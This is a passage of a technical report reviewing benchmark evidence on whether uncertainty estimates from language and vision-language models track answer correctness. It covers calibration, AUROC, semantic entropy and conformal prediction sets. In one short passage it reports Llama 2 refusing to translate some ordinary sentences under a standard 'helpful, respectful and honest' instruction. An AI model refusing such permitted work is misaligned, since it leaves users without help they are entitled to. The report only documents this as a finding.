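# How well uncertainty estimates track correctness in language and multimodal models: the benchmark evidence

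## What an uncertainty estimate is and how its link to correctness is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text and answers in text. Both write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader cannot tell from the wording which answers to distrust. An uncertainty estimate is a number meant to measure how likely an answer is to be wrong, and confidence is its opposite. If these estimates are reliable, a hospital or law firm could let the system answer only when uncertainty is low and pass the other cases to a person, which researchers call selective prediction.

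Published studies disagree about whether uncertainty estimates track correctness, and much of the disagreement comes from terminology. "Uncertainty" covers at least five different signals, and "related to correctness" covers several different statistics. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models and found that 146 of them test their estimates against the correctness of the answer.

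### Five kinds of signal

Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who asks a model for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The model gives a wrong figure and, when asked how sure it is, replies "100% confident". The accepted record is −89.2 °C (−128.6 °F), measured at Vostok station in 1983. The same question, with invented replies and probabilities, can show how each signal works.

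The cheapest signal is a token-probability score. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the score combines the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the answer. Suppose the answer "−89.2 °C" takes four tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.32, the probability of the whole answer. The raw product has an obvious fault: every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so long answers look doubtful merely for being long. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore use a form that corrects for length:

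uncertainty = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, given the question and the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. For the four tokens above, the uncertainty is 0.25. The correction introduces its own distortion. If the model puts the same figure in a full sentence, adding twelve routine tokens at 0.95 each, the uncertainty falls to 0.10, although the doubtful token in the figure still has a probability of 0.5. Multiple-choice exams avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter and researchers can read its probability directly.

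Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on one temperature but split it between the Celsius and Fahrenheit versions, and the score will then look uncertain only because of the choice of unit.

Sampling consistency doesn't use the model's probabilities. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling turned on, and count how often each answer comes back. Suppose ten runs produce "−89.2 °C" four times, "−128.6 °F" three times, "−94 °C" twice and "−68 °C" once. The most common answer has a 40% share if answers are matched as exact text, but 70% if they are matched by meaning, because −89.2 °C and −128.6 °F are the same temperature.

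Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the replies by meaning before measuring their spread. A second model, typically a small one that judges whether one sentence follows from another, compares the replies in pairs and groups two together when each follows from the other. The score is the entropy of the group shares, −Σ p log p, which is zero when all replies agree and grows as they scatter. With natural logarithms, the ten replies score 1.28 as strings and 0.80 after grouping into shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. The original version weights each group by the token probabilities of its members, while a later version counts replies and so works even where the provider hides the probabilities. The score depends heavily on the grouping step, and would stay at 1.28 if the comparison model could not convert Fahrenheit.

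Both sampling methods miss errors that a model repeats consistently. If it learned a wrong figure in training and gives it in all ten runs, consistency is perfect and semantic entropy is zero. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result. Semantic entropy is also a score for the question, not for any one answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use "uncertainty" for such scores and "confidence" for scores about a particular answer. In the Antarctic example, semantic entropy is 0.80 for every reply, right or wrong, while consistency after grouping is 70% for −89.2 °C and 20% for −94 °C.

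Stated confidence is the number or phrase that the model writes about its own answer, such as "90% sure" or "probably". A number can be used as it is, but for phrases, Tao and colleagues have a separate language model read the answer and turn its hedges into a score. Stated confidence can be obtained from any chatbot in a single run. However, the "100% confident" in the Antarctic exchange is itself generated text, and it need not match the token probabilities or how much repeated answers vary.

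The remaining family of methods uses the model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers usually collect answers, mark them right or wrong, and train a small classifier (a probe) to predict the mark from the activations. For the Antarctic question, a probe might output a 30% chance of error after one run, without a second reply for comparison. The method requires access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers, and a probe that works on trivia may not work on other subjects, such as law.

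### Calibration and discrimination

Uncertainty estimates can be checked for calibration and discrimination on a set of answers that each have a confidence and are marked right or wrong. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well an estimate gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones.

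The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The value depends somewhat on the choice of bins, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, uses fifteen bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), on detecting errors in language models, uses ten bins that hold equal numbers of answers.

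The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting as half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it also suits semantic entropy, which is not a probability and must be converted into one before ECE can be computed.

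The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of exactly 0, because all its answers fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy. Yet every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence score is useless for choosing which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this kind of constant score as its reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE.

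Two more invented models, also right 70% of the time, help illustrate the three measures. A "sorting" model assigns 95% confidence to half of its answers, of which 95% are right, and 45% confidence to the other half, of which 45% are right. An "overconfident" model has the same accuracy in each half but assigns them 99% and 90% confidence.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
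| Sorting: 95% on one half, 45% on the other | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident: 99% on one half, 90% on the other | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The overconfident model has a worse Brier score than the constant one, even though its confidence scores separate good answers from bad and the constant model's do not. A decomposition that *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions shows why. The Brier score equals a miscalibration term, minus resolution (how far the accuracy of each group departs from the overall accuracy), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the overconfident model, miscalibration adds 0.10 to the score and resolution subtracts only 0.06.

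Both mismatches occur in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before they are converted to probabilities. The fitted constants were mostly between 5 and 10, large enough to lower confidence on all questions alike. This lowered the ECE by bringing confidence closer to average accuracy, but the AUROC remained unsatisfactory. *Know When You're Wrong* found strong discrimination but a high ECE across several model families.

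Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration should count for more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged, and considers the measure less useful for deployment. The case for AUROC seems stronger when deciding which answers to withhold, because miscalibrated scores can be mapped onto realistic probabilities using some marked answers, without changing their order, but no remapping can make a constant score rank anything. A patient who sees "90%" on a screen and has to act on it needs that number to be calibrated. The field leans towards ranking.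 Of the 146 correctness papers that Liang and colleagues counted, 81 report only ranking measures.

All of these measures depend on the answers being marked correctly. A strict comparison with "−89.2 °C" would mark "−128.6 °F" as wrong, though it is the same temperature in Fahrenheit. Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of marking rule profoundly affects the conclusions drawn from an experiment.

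### How weak is a "weak correlation"?

Some studies report a correlation coefficient between uncertainty and correctness instead of ECE or AUROC. When correctness is coded as 1 or 0, the Pearson coefficient depends on both how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones and what share of the answers are right. The model's accuracy therefore affects a figure that readers will take to describe its uncertainty estimate.

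Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, sets out the conversion. Assume that the uncertainty scores of right answers and of wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random wrong answer's score and a random right answer's score is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The chance that this difference is positive is the AUROC:

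AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size of the correlation is

r = d ÷ √(d² + 1/(pq))

where p is the share of right answers and q the share of wrong ones. The term 1/(pq) equals 4 when half the answers are right and 11.1 when nine in ten are, so the same separation d yields a smaller r for the more accurate model. Salgado tabulates the results, of which these are a few:

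| AUROC | r at 50% accuracy | r at 70% | r at 80% | r at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

An AUROC of 0.60, not far above guessing, is a correlation of about 0.18 when half the answers are right. An AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.51 at 50% accuracy but only about 0.34 at 90%, and none of that drop comes from a worse ranking. (The sign is negative if one correlates uncertainty with correctness and positive if one correlates confidence with it. The table gives sizes.)

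These differences are large enough that the same body of results could be described as weak or strong. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026), published AUROCs on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. By Salgado's figures, that range covers correlations from 0.22 (AUROC 0.70 at 90% accuracy) to 0.59 (AUROC 0.85 at 50% accuracy). Psychologists commonly treat a correlation of 0.1 as small, 0.3 as moderate and 0.5 as large.

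Real uncertainty scores are seldom normally distributed. Stated confidence, for example, tends to cluster at a few round numbers, so the table is only a guide. The dependence on accuracy does not require normal distributions, though. Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, examined it outside language models, in the risk assessments of 60,415 Canadian offenders. They correlated each of 109 yes-or-no items with the officer's overall rating of risk. The further an item's frequency was from 50%, the smaller its correlation with the rating, and this relationship was very strong (r = −0.81). For items that applied to fewer than 10% or more than 90% of offenders, the correlations were generally no higher than about 0.20. Of the six measures they compared, the area under the curve was least affected by an item's frequency.

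Rank correlations also depend on the model's accuracy. Kendall's tau counts the pairs that two variables put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) gives its relation to the area under the curve. For a signal that points the right way, AUROC = 0.5 + τ/(4pq), where p and q are the proportions of right and wrong answers. An estimate that ranks every wrong answer as more uncertain than every right one has an AUROC of 1, but its tau, without a correction for ties, is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and only 0.18 at 90%. A small tau from an accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates are poor. Judging them also requires the accuracy or, preferably, the AUROC.

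### Three claims that share a name

The literature also conflates claims about different correlations. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, for instance, uses "weak correlation" for the link between calibration and discrimination across confidence scores, which does not directly measure whether uncertain answers are wrong. Studies that do concern accuracy make three different claims. Each study discussed in the following sections provides evidence for one of these claims, but not automatically for the other two.

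The within-model claim is that a single model's uncertain answers are more often wrong than its confident ones. This is the claim that matters to a user who has one model and must decide which of its answers to check. It concerns individual answers, so AUROC is the natural measure. Liang and colleagues found fairly clear support for it when they trained probes on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three question sets. For one Qwen model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a probe that used only the meanings of repeated answers reached an AUROC of 0.87. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.88, and adding internal activations raised it to 0.91. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same model's AUROC was about 0.80 whichever signals the probe used. Across all models and question sets, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. The probes had the advantage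 of training on marked answers, and ready-made estimators such as semantic entropy did no better than the corresponding probe and often did worse.

The across-model claim can mean either that more accurate models are less uncertain on average or that they have better uncertainty estimates, meaning a lower ECE or a higher AUROC. In both versions each model contributes one data point, so a comparison of eight models has only eight points, no matter how many questions each model answered. Benchmarks that use conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of candidate answers, typically compare models this way.

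Comparing average confidence with accuracy across models doesn't show whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose each of ten models attaches its own overall accuracy to every answer, so that one always reports 55%, another 70% and a third 90%. Confidence and accuracy then correlate perfectly across the ten models, but the AUROC within each is 0.5 because its confidence never varies. Two models can also both rank their answers well while the more accurate one shows more uncertainty on average, because its training left it with flatter probabilities.

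The difficulty claim is that when researchers make a question harder, by blurring an image or removing information from the prompt, uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. It compares versions of a task. A positive result suggests that a system could detect degraded inputs, but it can be mistaken for evidence of the within-model claim if the analyst pools the versions. Suppose a VLM answers 100 questions about sharp photographs, with 90% confidence on each and 90 right, and 100 about blurred ones, with 50% confidence on each and 50 right. Within either set the confidence is constant, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the 200 answers raises the AUROC to 0.74, because most of the errors are on the blurred photographs. These confidence scores would not help a hospital whose scans are all of similar quality identify which answers are wrong.

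## Correlation answer by answer: the first studies and the reviews that repeated them

In 2022 the evidence seemed to support the within-model claim. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic language models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The models answered with the letter of an option, so the researchers could measure the probability given to each one. For the largest models, these probabilities came close to the share of right answers on MMLU, on the BIG-Bench task collection, and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

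Much of this depended on the lettered format, which keeps an answer's probability from being split across different wordings. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell significantly. Models further trained on human feedback, as chat assistants are, looked miscalibrated until the researchers rescaled their probabilities with a temperature.

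For open questions, they used a signal called P(True). The model writes an answer and is then asked in a second prompt whether that answer is true. The probability it assigns to "True" is the confidence score. Keeping only answers that scored above 0.5 raised accuracy on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, code and story completion, which is direct evidence that the score separates right answers from wrong ones. In a less successful experiment, models were trained to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the predictions still somewhat distinguished the maths and code questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated on those subjects.

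### Twelve methods on text and code

Results for free-text answers were much less clear. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve uncertainty estimates, and a later revision also covers GPT-4o. Four of the estimates use token probabilities. They take the average or maximum, over the tokens of an answer, of either −log p or the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Two others measure consistency across samples. The model answers five more times with random sampling, and the score is one minus the average similarity of these replies, either to each other or to the original answer. The remaining six change a single token of the answer, such as the one the model was least sure of, and measure how much the new continuations differ.

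The language tasks were news summaries, long explanatory answers, search-engine questions and translation between French and English. Huang and colleagues scored each answer by how close its meaning was to a reference text, rather than marking it right or wrong. They measured closeness with sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and correlated the score with uncertainty, so a useful estimate should have a negative Pearson coefficient. The table gives the spread of coefficients across eight models for the average token score and for resampling against the original answer.

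| Task | Token score, eight models | Resampling, eight models | Resampling, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | −0.62 to −0.11 | −0.74 to −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Long explanations | −0.28 to +0.20 | −0.38 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Search questions | −0.19 to +0.27 | −0.43 to −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Translation | −0.27 to +0.15 | −0.77 to +0.13 | −0.54 |

Across the 32 model-task pairs, the median coefficient is −0.13 for the token score and −0.30 for resampling, which psychologists would call small and moderate. Resampling may do better partly because sentence embeddings are used to measure both how much the replies differ and how good they are. The OpenAI models answered only 100 items per task, too few for a coefficient weaker than about −0.20 to differ reliably from zero. Five of the eight resampling coefficients for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are weaker than that.

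The coefficients depend on the prompt as well as the model. Llama 2 did badly on translation, where the best coefficient from any method was −0.19. The researchers traced this to a standard opening instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest, which made the model refuse to translate some sentences and begin other translations by thanking the user for their kind instructions. Without the instruction, the best coefficient was −0.75.

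Huang and colleagues also found uncertainty least informative for models that were either very good or very poor at a task. They suggest that in these cases random variation in wording outweighs the differences between answers. Another, simpler reason is that when nearly all the answers are of similar quality, quality varies too little for any score to correlate strongly with it. The same happens when answers are marked only right or wrong and nearly all of them get the same mark.

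Some of the token-changing methods tended to assign higher uncertainty to better outputs. For Phi-3 on news summaries, the uncertainty from one method correlated at +0.58 with quality. Case studies suggested that when a model failed to follow the instruction, it continued the article whichever token the researchers changed, whereas changing a token affected the output more when the model was doing the task correctly.

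For code, the researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, and they reported AUROC. For four open models that specialise in code, resampling scored 0.67 to 0.75 on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and 0.58 to 0.62 on the entry-level problems of MBPP. For GPT-4o, it scored 0.34 on HumanEval, which is worse than guessing, but the sample was only 40 problems. Subtle errors were harder to detect. When correct programs were mixed with faulty ones that still ran, the best AUROC for the open models was on average 0.095 lower than when they were mixed with programs that would not run at all.

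### Confident errors and sound answers with high uncertainty

The study's sixth finding is that "uncertainty is not always correlated to inaccuracy", which Huang and colleagues support with two examples. In the first, Gemma 2 was asked to summarise a first-person news article in which a triathlon participant describes her training. Instead, the model went on writing in her voice, repeating near-identical sentences. Resampling and changing tokens produced much the same text each time, so the uncertainty was low even though the answer was entirely wrong.

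In the second example, GPT-3.5 summarized a report about a fire at a park. The reference summary contains two facts, that there was a fire and that nobody was hurt. All five resampled summaries included both, but each added other details, such as who owned the park or what it was for. These additions moved the summaries apart in the embedding space, so the uncertainty estimate was high even though the answer was sound.

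The two failures need different remedies. The triathlon error appeared in every sample, so catching it requires other information, such as the original article. The park summaries disagreed only in what they added, and a better way of comparing samples could ignore these additions. Semantic entropy might not, because summaries with different extra details do not follow from one another. Longer answers leave more room for such differences.

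Neither example shows how common these cases are. Even an estimate with an AUROC of 0.90 misranks one in ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so exceptions can occur whether the relation is strong or weak. The coefficients in the table are better evidence of its strength than the sixth finding.

### Reviews that ran the methods side by side

Surveys of the field have since run their own comparisons, mostly on short factual questions. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested seven methods on seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.2, though not every method on every model. The datasets were TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. These are the AUROC ranges across models for three of the methods:

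| Signal | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.53–0.79 | 0.41–0.83 | 0.51–0.67 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 0.54–0.70 | 0.26–0.87 | 0.52–0.65 |
| Stated confidence, with written reasoning | 0.53–0.66 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.50–0.63 |

Stated confidence was closest to chance overall. The highest AUROCs on TriviaQA came from plain answer probabilities, with 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-4o. Semantic entropy had the lowest calibration error on Natural Questions, at 0.02 to 0.03 for two open models, but its AUROC on TriviaQA was not consistently higher than that of methods that need less computation.

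The marking makes these figures hard to trust. Abbasli and colleagues counted an answer as right if its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference, passed 0.3. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning on TriviaQA, its average BLEU fell from 0.72 to 0.05, and its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.57. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the low BLEU to wordier answers, and GPT-4 surely had not lost most of its trivia knowledge. The drop in AUROC may therefore come more from the marking than from the uncertainty estimate.

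The TruthfulQA column is even less reliable. One setting for the model Mistral has a Brier score of 0.007 and an AUROC of 0.55. That combination is hard to get unless almost all the answers received the same mark, and in that case the AUROC depends on the few that didn't. Platt scaling passes confidence scores through an S-shaped curve and should not reorder them, but it moved GPT-4's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91. An AUROC of 0.16 from this dataset is therefore weak evidence that stated confidence tends to be higher on wrong answers than on correct ones.

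*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead of word overlap to judge whether each answer matched the reference. It tested twelve methods on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with twenty extra samples per question. Perplexity, a token-probability score averaged over the answer, performed close to chance on both TruthfulQA and the science exam SciQ. INSIDE, which measures how far the model's internal activations differ between replies, performed close to chance on TruthfulQA and worse than chance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

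No method did well on every dataset. Stated confidence, requested in a second turn, did best on TruthfulQA but was among the worst on TriviaQA. Methods that check whether replies follow from one another, including semantic entropy, led on TriviaQA and GSM8K but did poorly on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that most models of that period got wrong. On email subject lines, all twelve methods scored between 0.51 and 0.59. On German–English translation, scores ranged from 0.48 for perplexity to 0.69 for P(True).

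*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger comparison, of 21 methods on five models, and shows how much the choice of model matters. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA and then on GSM8K, for models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. "Average similarity" compares the meaning of repeated replies in pairs, without sorting them into groups.

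| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of whole answer | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 / 0.46 | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.60 |
| Average similarity | 0.70 / 0.46 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
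| P(True) | 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.86 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.63 |

Ou and colleagues conclude that average similarity and a closely related method "consistently outperform" the other approaches, which is true of their ranking averaged over seven measures but not of every model. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 4B, the probability of the answer and P(True) both do much better than average similarity and need far less computation. With Llama 3.2 3B, average similarity beats both, and P(True) is no better than chance. A developer who picked a method from the overall ranking could easily pick the wrong one for their model.

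The figures on GSM8K are low partly because these small models, with no room to write out their working, got nearly every problem wrong. That left few right answers to rank, so the AUROCs have standard errors of up to about five points. Agreement between replies is also less informative when a model has no way to reach the right answer, which is consistent with the poor results of the same methods on SimpleQA.

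### How strong the relation is

For short factual questions, "weak" understates how well the better estimates track correctness. Llama 3.2 3B answers about half of TriviaQA correctly. At that accuracy, the AUROC of 0.84 for average similarity corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 under Salgado's conversion, which is large by the usual convention. On the same model and questions, the probability of the answer has an AUROC of 0.60 and a correlation of about 0.18. A study that tested only answer probability would correctly report a weak relation for that method, but its result would not apply to average similarity.

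Accuracy explains some of the remaining low correlation coefficients. The same model gets roughly 7% of the GSM8K problems right when it answers without showing its working, and at that accuracy an AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. At 50% accuracy, the same AUROC would correspond to a correlation of 0.30.

"Weak" is a fairer description for free text, where the study by Huang and colleagues found a median correlation of only −0.13 for token scores. The median for resampling was −0.30. If half the answers counted as right, that would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.67, meaning that the estimate would correctly rank a right answer against a wrong one in about two of three pairs. An editor could use such an estimate to decide which summaries to read first, but would have little reason to leave the others unread.

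## Prediction-set benchmarks: do more accurate models show less uncertainty?

Three benchmarks used the same method to test whether more accurate models are less uncertain. Their stated conclusions differ much more than the numbers in their tables. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, reported that language models with higher accuracy may be less certain. Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, reported that the uncertainty of vision-language models (VLMs) "is not aligned with their accuracy". Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025; conference version 2026), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, found that more certain VLMs are more accurate.

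All three studies measure uncertainty by the size of a prediction set, the group of answer options that a method called conformal prediction does not rule out. A model counts as certain if one option remains and uncertain if five remain.

### From option probabilities to a prediction set

Conformal prediction starts from the probabilities that a model gives to the lettered options of a multiple-choice question. It returns a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the researchers choose in advance, which was 90% in all three studies. This requires some questions with known answers. The researchers used half of each dataset for that purpose, as a calibration set, and tested on the other half. The procedure has four steps:

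1. Choose a score that is high when an option fits the model's output badly. The simplest one, known as LAC (for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier"), is one minus the option's probability.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for every calibration question.
3. Sort these n scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the threshold. With 5,000 calibration questions, that is the 4,501st.
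4. For each new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

The 90% rate follows from a counting argument. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of 5,001 positions among the calibration scores. So the chance that it falls at or below the 4,501st calibration score is at least 4,501 ÷ 5,001, or just over 90%. This holds however poor a model's probabilities are, but a poor model needs larger sets to reach the target.

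Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, is an average over all questions, so the sets may miss the right answer more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Coverage also depends on the new questions resembling those used for calibration. When Azad and colleagues calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, it ranged from 83% to 100%.

Here is an invented question with six options. The last column gives each option's score under a second method, adaptive prediction sets (APS), which adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to that option.

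| Option | Probability | LAC score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| F | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Suppose the calibration questions gave a LAC threshold of 0.88. An option then needs a probability of at least 0.12 to be included, so the set is A, B and C, and its size is 3. APS has its own threshold. If it is 0.96, the set also includes D and its size is 4.

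The two scores differ most when a model is confident. Suppose that on another question the model gives A a probability of 0.90, B 0.04 and C 0.03. LAC keeps only A. APS also keeps B, because the running total after B is only 0.94. Under APS, even a right answer has a high score if the model gave it a high probability. This pushes the threshold up towards 1 and lets in options with very low probabilities. APS sets are therefore usually larger, and they often contain the right answer well over 90% of the time.

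### Accuracy is part of the measure

Ye and colleagues prefer set size to entropy because entropy does not depend on whether the model is right. Shuffling a question's probabilities among its options leaves the entropy unchanged, even if the probability of the right answer drops from 0.90 to 0.02. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark that applies conformal prediction to models that look up documents before answering, makes the same argument.

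This advantage complicates any comparison with accuracy. The threshold comes from the scores of right answers, so a model's accuracy influences its set size from the start. The least possible influence is easy to work out. In these studies a set normally contains the model's top choice, and Ye and colleagues insert that choice whenever a set would otherwise be empty. If the top choice is right on a share a of the questions, the additional options must supply the right answer on a further 0.9 − a. Hence

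average set size ≥ 1 + (0.9 − a)

for any a below 0.9. A model with 60% accuracy needs at least 1.3 options on average, and one with 30% needs at least 1.6. Real sets are much larger, because most of the added options are wrong too.

A model that is right more than 90% of the time can meet the 90% target with one option per question. Qwen-14B answered 91.5% of the reading questions in Ye and colleagues' benchmark correctly, and its average LAC set had 1.00 options. The set size would have been the same whether the model was very sure or only moderately sure of its answers. To learn more from set size about such a model, the target would have to be stricter than 90%.

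Some correlation between accuracy and set size is therefore built in. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that better models reach the same coverage with smaller sets, and presents this as support for measuring uncertainty by set size. This support is fairly weak, because a measure that only restated accuracy would produce the same pattern.

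### Eleven language models on five tasks

Ye and colleagues built five tasks of 10,000 questions each: exam questions from MMLU, reading comprehension, choosing how a described event continues, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing a summary of a news article. Each question had four ordinary options plus "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. The main comparison covers eleven open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2023 or early 2024, and averages the results over LAC and APS and over three prompt wordings.

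The study's most striking example is the dialogue task, where InternLM-7B was 19.34 percentage points more accurate than MPT-7B but had a slightly larger average set size (3.63 against 3.59). The researchers cite a similar reversal on three of the other tasks and conclude that higher accuracy does not necessarily mean lower uncertainty.

As a statement about what can happen, this is correct. As a description of the results it is misleading, as the averages over the five tasks show. (The last column leaves out the two added options.)

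| Model | Accuracy | Set size | Set size, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 2.43 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 2.63 | 2.33 |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 3.41 | 3.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 3.09 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 3.13 | 3.22 |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 3.57 | 3.74 |
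| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 3.75 | 3.76 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the models' rankings by accuracy, highest first, and by set size, smallest first, agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and no models tie, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models. InternLM-7B ranks seventh by accuracy and ninth by set size, two other models' ranks differ by one place, and the rest match exactly. Σd² is therefore 6, which gives a correlation of 0.97 for the eleven models. This is positive because the smallest sets rank first; the correlation between accuracy and set size itself is −0.97, close to a perfect inverse order.

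This coefficient and the other rank correlations below were calculated for this report from the papers' published tables, except those from a study by Tu and colleagues, which appear in that study. For the models Ye and colleagues tested, the correlations on single tasks are −0.95 for event continuations, −0.93 for reading, −0.88 for dialogue, −0.86 for exam questions and −0.81 for summaries. In an extended comparison in the paper's appendix, which covers 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the correlation is −0.98.

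Across the five tasks, there are 275 comparisons of two models on the same task. The more accurate model has the larger prediction sets in 34 of them, or about one in eight. When results are averaged over all tasks, this happens in only 2 of 55 pairs, both involving InternLM-7B.

### What produced the reversals

The four reversals that Ye and colleagues single out look less impressive when the average is split into its components. Each cell below gives the more accurate model's set size first, then the less accurate model's.

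| Task and models | Accuracy gap | As reported | LAC only | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: InternLM-7B, MPT-7B | 19.3 points | 3.63 / 3.59 | 3.54 / 3.62 | 3.13 / 3.75 |
| Continuations: Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 14.5 points | 2.02 / 1.88 | 1.01 / 1.53 | 1.54 / 1.77 |
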